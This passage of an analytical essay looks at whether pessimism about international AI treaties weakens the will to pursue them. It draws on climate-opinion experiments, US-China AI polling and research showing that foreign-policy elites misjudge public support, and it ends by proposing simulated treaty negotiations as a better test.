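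Many researchers read this gap as pluralistic ignorance that holds back action. But saying yes to the question costs nothing, so part of the gap may arise because people overstate their own generosity and are more realistic about everybody else's. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports that researchers led by Kevin Tiede told one group of participants that 4% of people had actually donated. If so few people give when asked for real money, a guess of 43% could overestimate how many would give, even though it is far below the share who say they would.

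The same ambiguity affects AI. A poll might show that most Chinese and American officials say they would accept limits if the other side did. A sceptic could know this and still doubt that they would act on their answers, so publishing the poll would not refute the sceptic.

### A correction that lasted and changed little

An experiment in Germany followed people for longer. Shortly before the 2021 federal election, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, surveyed 2,801 people and showed half of them a page of real poll results. These included 78% support for closing all coal-fired power stations by 2038 and 73% support for taxing aviation fuel. After the election, about two weeks later, 2,019 of the participants answered again:

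| What the researchers measured | Effect straight away | Effect about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at public opinion | Not measured | 2 to 3 percentage points higher on four of five statements |
| How likely parliament was to pass each policy | 0.09 to 0.15 higher on a five-point scale, for three of four policies | None |
| Own support for the policies | None | None |
| Plans to fly less, change energy supplier or leave the car at home | None | None |

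The second row is the most relevant to treaty pessimism because it records whether people thought a policy could happen. Learning that others supported climate policy made the policy seem more achievable for a short time, but it did not increase people's own support, even on the day the policy seemed more achievable.

This is weak evidence against the idea that people drop a policy because they think it is doomed. Perceived chances shifted so little that any resulting change in support might have been too small to detect. Among people who started with the lowest guesses about public opinion, the perceived chance of drastic climate measures rose by 0.33, about three times the average rise, but their own support did not clearly rise either. The election may also explain why the effect on perceived chances disappeared, because by the second survey people knew who had won.

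Participants also had little misperception to correct. Before seeing the polls, the typical participant guessed that 47% of Germans supported a general carbon tax and 33% supported a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by 2030. Actual support in the same survey was 41% and 28%. Seeing the poll results, some of which came from more favourably worded questions, raised these guesses further. The 28-point gap for Germany in the global survey came from a different question, about giving up income, so whether people underestimate public support can depend on what researchers ask.

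### Discouraging messages

Most of these experiments gave people good news about others, but the argument against treaty pessimism concerns bad news. Barnfield and colleagues describe a 2014 American experiment by Bolsen, Leeper and Shapiro that tried both. Some participants read a false claim that only a small minority of Americans believed that humans cause climate change and would consider driving smaller cars, travelling less or supporting laws to cut emissions. They became less willing to act and less convinced that acting would help. Telling participants that a majority would do these things often had no effect.

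If the same asymmetry held for treaties, pessimists could do damage that optimists would struggle to repair, but one experiment is not enough to establish the asymmetry. In Tiede's study, people who were told that only 4% had donated reported no more willingness to discuss climate change, sign petitions or donate than people who were told nothing. None of the messages had an obvious effect on real donations. Tiede told Carbon Brief that "just telling people how many people support climate action is likely not enough".

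Mildenberger and Tingley report that, in a 1993 experiment, Keltner and Robinson led negotiators to believe that they disagreed with the other side when their views were actually similar, and that this made cooperation harder. This experiment is more relevant to AI treaties than a survey about carbon taxes. An American delegation convinced that China sees the danger as purely theoretical might read a cautious question as a refusal.

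GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey published in 2019, also tested how messages about competition with China affect Americans' views on AI. Some participants read that the United States had to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a control group read neither kind of message. The call to stay ahead had no measurable effect, including on support for working with China. One of the two warnings lowered support for military investment in AI, but the other had no clear effect. On average, Americans put the likelihood that the two countries would cooperate on particular AI problems between 40% and 48%. None of the messages was designed to change that estimate.

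Newer polls have mixed results. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when people believed that another country was already working on them. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, support for rapid AI development rose by 14 points to 33% after people considered the risk that China would take the lead, though half still preferred limits. In April 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

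Rivalry with China seems to shift some people's views without producing a majority for racing. Views may shift more on weapons because a country that lacks a weapon its enemy has is in obvious danger, while a country with stricter rules for chatbots is not. An AI treaty would cover systems useful for both war and business, so people could react either way.

A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) comes closer to testing fatalism. Most of the Americans polled expected superhuman AI to be built, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could show that advanced AI was safe. Many must therefore have supported a pause while doubting that superhuman AI would be prevented. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and supporting a pause in a poll takes little effort. Even so, the answers show that expecting to lose does not stop people from telling a pollster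 what they want, though they may be less willing to devote a career to it.

### What officials think voters will accept

A government may also give up on a treaty because it expects its own voters to reject one. American foreign-policy professionals are bad at judging what the public supports. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared surveys of 4,852 professionals, including officials, academics and journalists, with surveys of 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The professionals' average guess was close to the truth on only one of 24 questions. Their guesses had almost no correlation with actual public support (0.06, where 1 would be perfect). In comparable studies of domestic policy, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.82.

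The professionals nearly always erred by thinking the public was more inward-looking than it was. In 2004, for example, 80% of them underestimated support for joining the International Criminal Court, and later 91% overestimated the wish to reduce America's commitment to NATO. Even professionals who favoured international cooperation underestimated how many voters agreed with them. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to an old stereotype of Americans as isolationist. In another experiment in 2018, the professionals' estimates of support for a NATO-backed military mission were less accurate than those of ordinary Americans.

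An American official could easily make the same mistake about AI and not propose a treaty, assuming that voters would never accept foreign inspectors. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 Americans, and after reading arguments for and against several proposals, majorities of both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody appears to have asked officials to guess that result.

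However, officials would not necessarily be wrong about voters' views on AI regulation in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules. Correcting officials' beliefs about voters might therefore make a treaty look easier in Britain or Germany without changing much in the United States and China, whose agreement it would need most.

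### From members of the public to negotiators

The people in most of these experiments had almost nothing at stake. Someone who gives 1% of their income when nobody else does loses only that 1%, but a government that stops training powerful AI while its rival continues might lose far more, so it has a stronger reason to care what the rival will do. By that reasoning, the small effects in surveys understate how much expectations matter to states.

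Governments also have intelligence services, satellite images and years of dealing with the same opponent, whereas a survey respondent reads one sentence on a screen. A pessimistic essay should therefore influence governments less. Diplomats may still rely on such essays when deciding what to propose to a minister, because following conventional wisdom carries no risk for them. It is unknown which of these effects is stronger, and the question cannot be resolved from the German and American surveys.

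A more basic difference is that Barnfield and colleagues could tell participants what earlier polls had found, whereas nobody can look up the probability that China would keep an AI treaty. A researcher therefore cannot "correct" a forecast of 10% in the same way. If the forecast is sound, a government that abandons it may sign an agreement that its rival then breaks. The experiments on false discouragement show that people can lose hope without good reason, but they do not show that pessimism about AI treaties is unfounded.

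Simulated negotiations would be a better test than another opinion poll. Researchers could recruit former diplomats and officials, give every team the same draft AI treaty, and show each team one of two genuine expert forecasts, one hopeful and one bleak. Some teams would read the forecast privately, while others would know that the opposing team had the same forecast. If teams given the bleak forecast abandoned treaties that teams given the hopeful one concluded, expectations would matter even to professionals. If this happened mainly when both sides knew that the other had read the forecast, the damage would come from common knowledge. If teams given the bleak forecast responded by asking for stronger inspections, voicing pessimism might improve a treaty.
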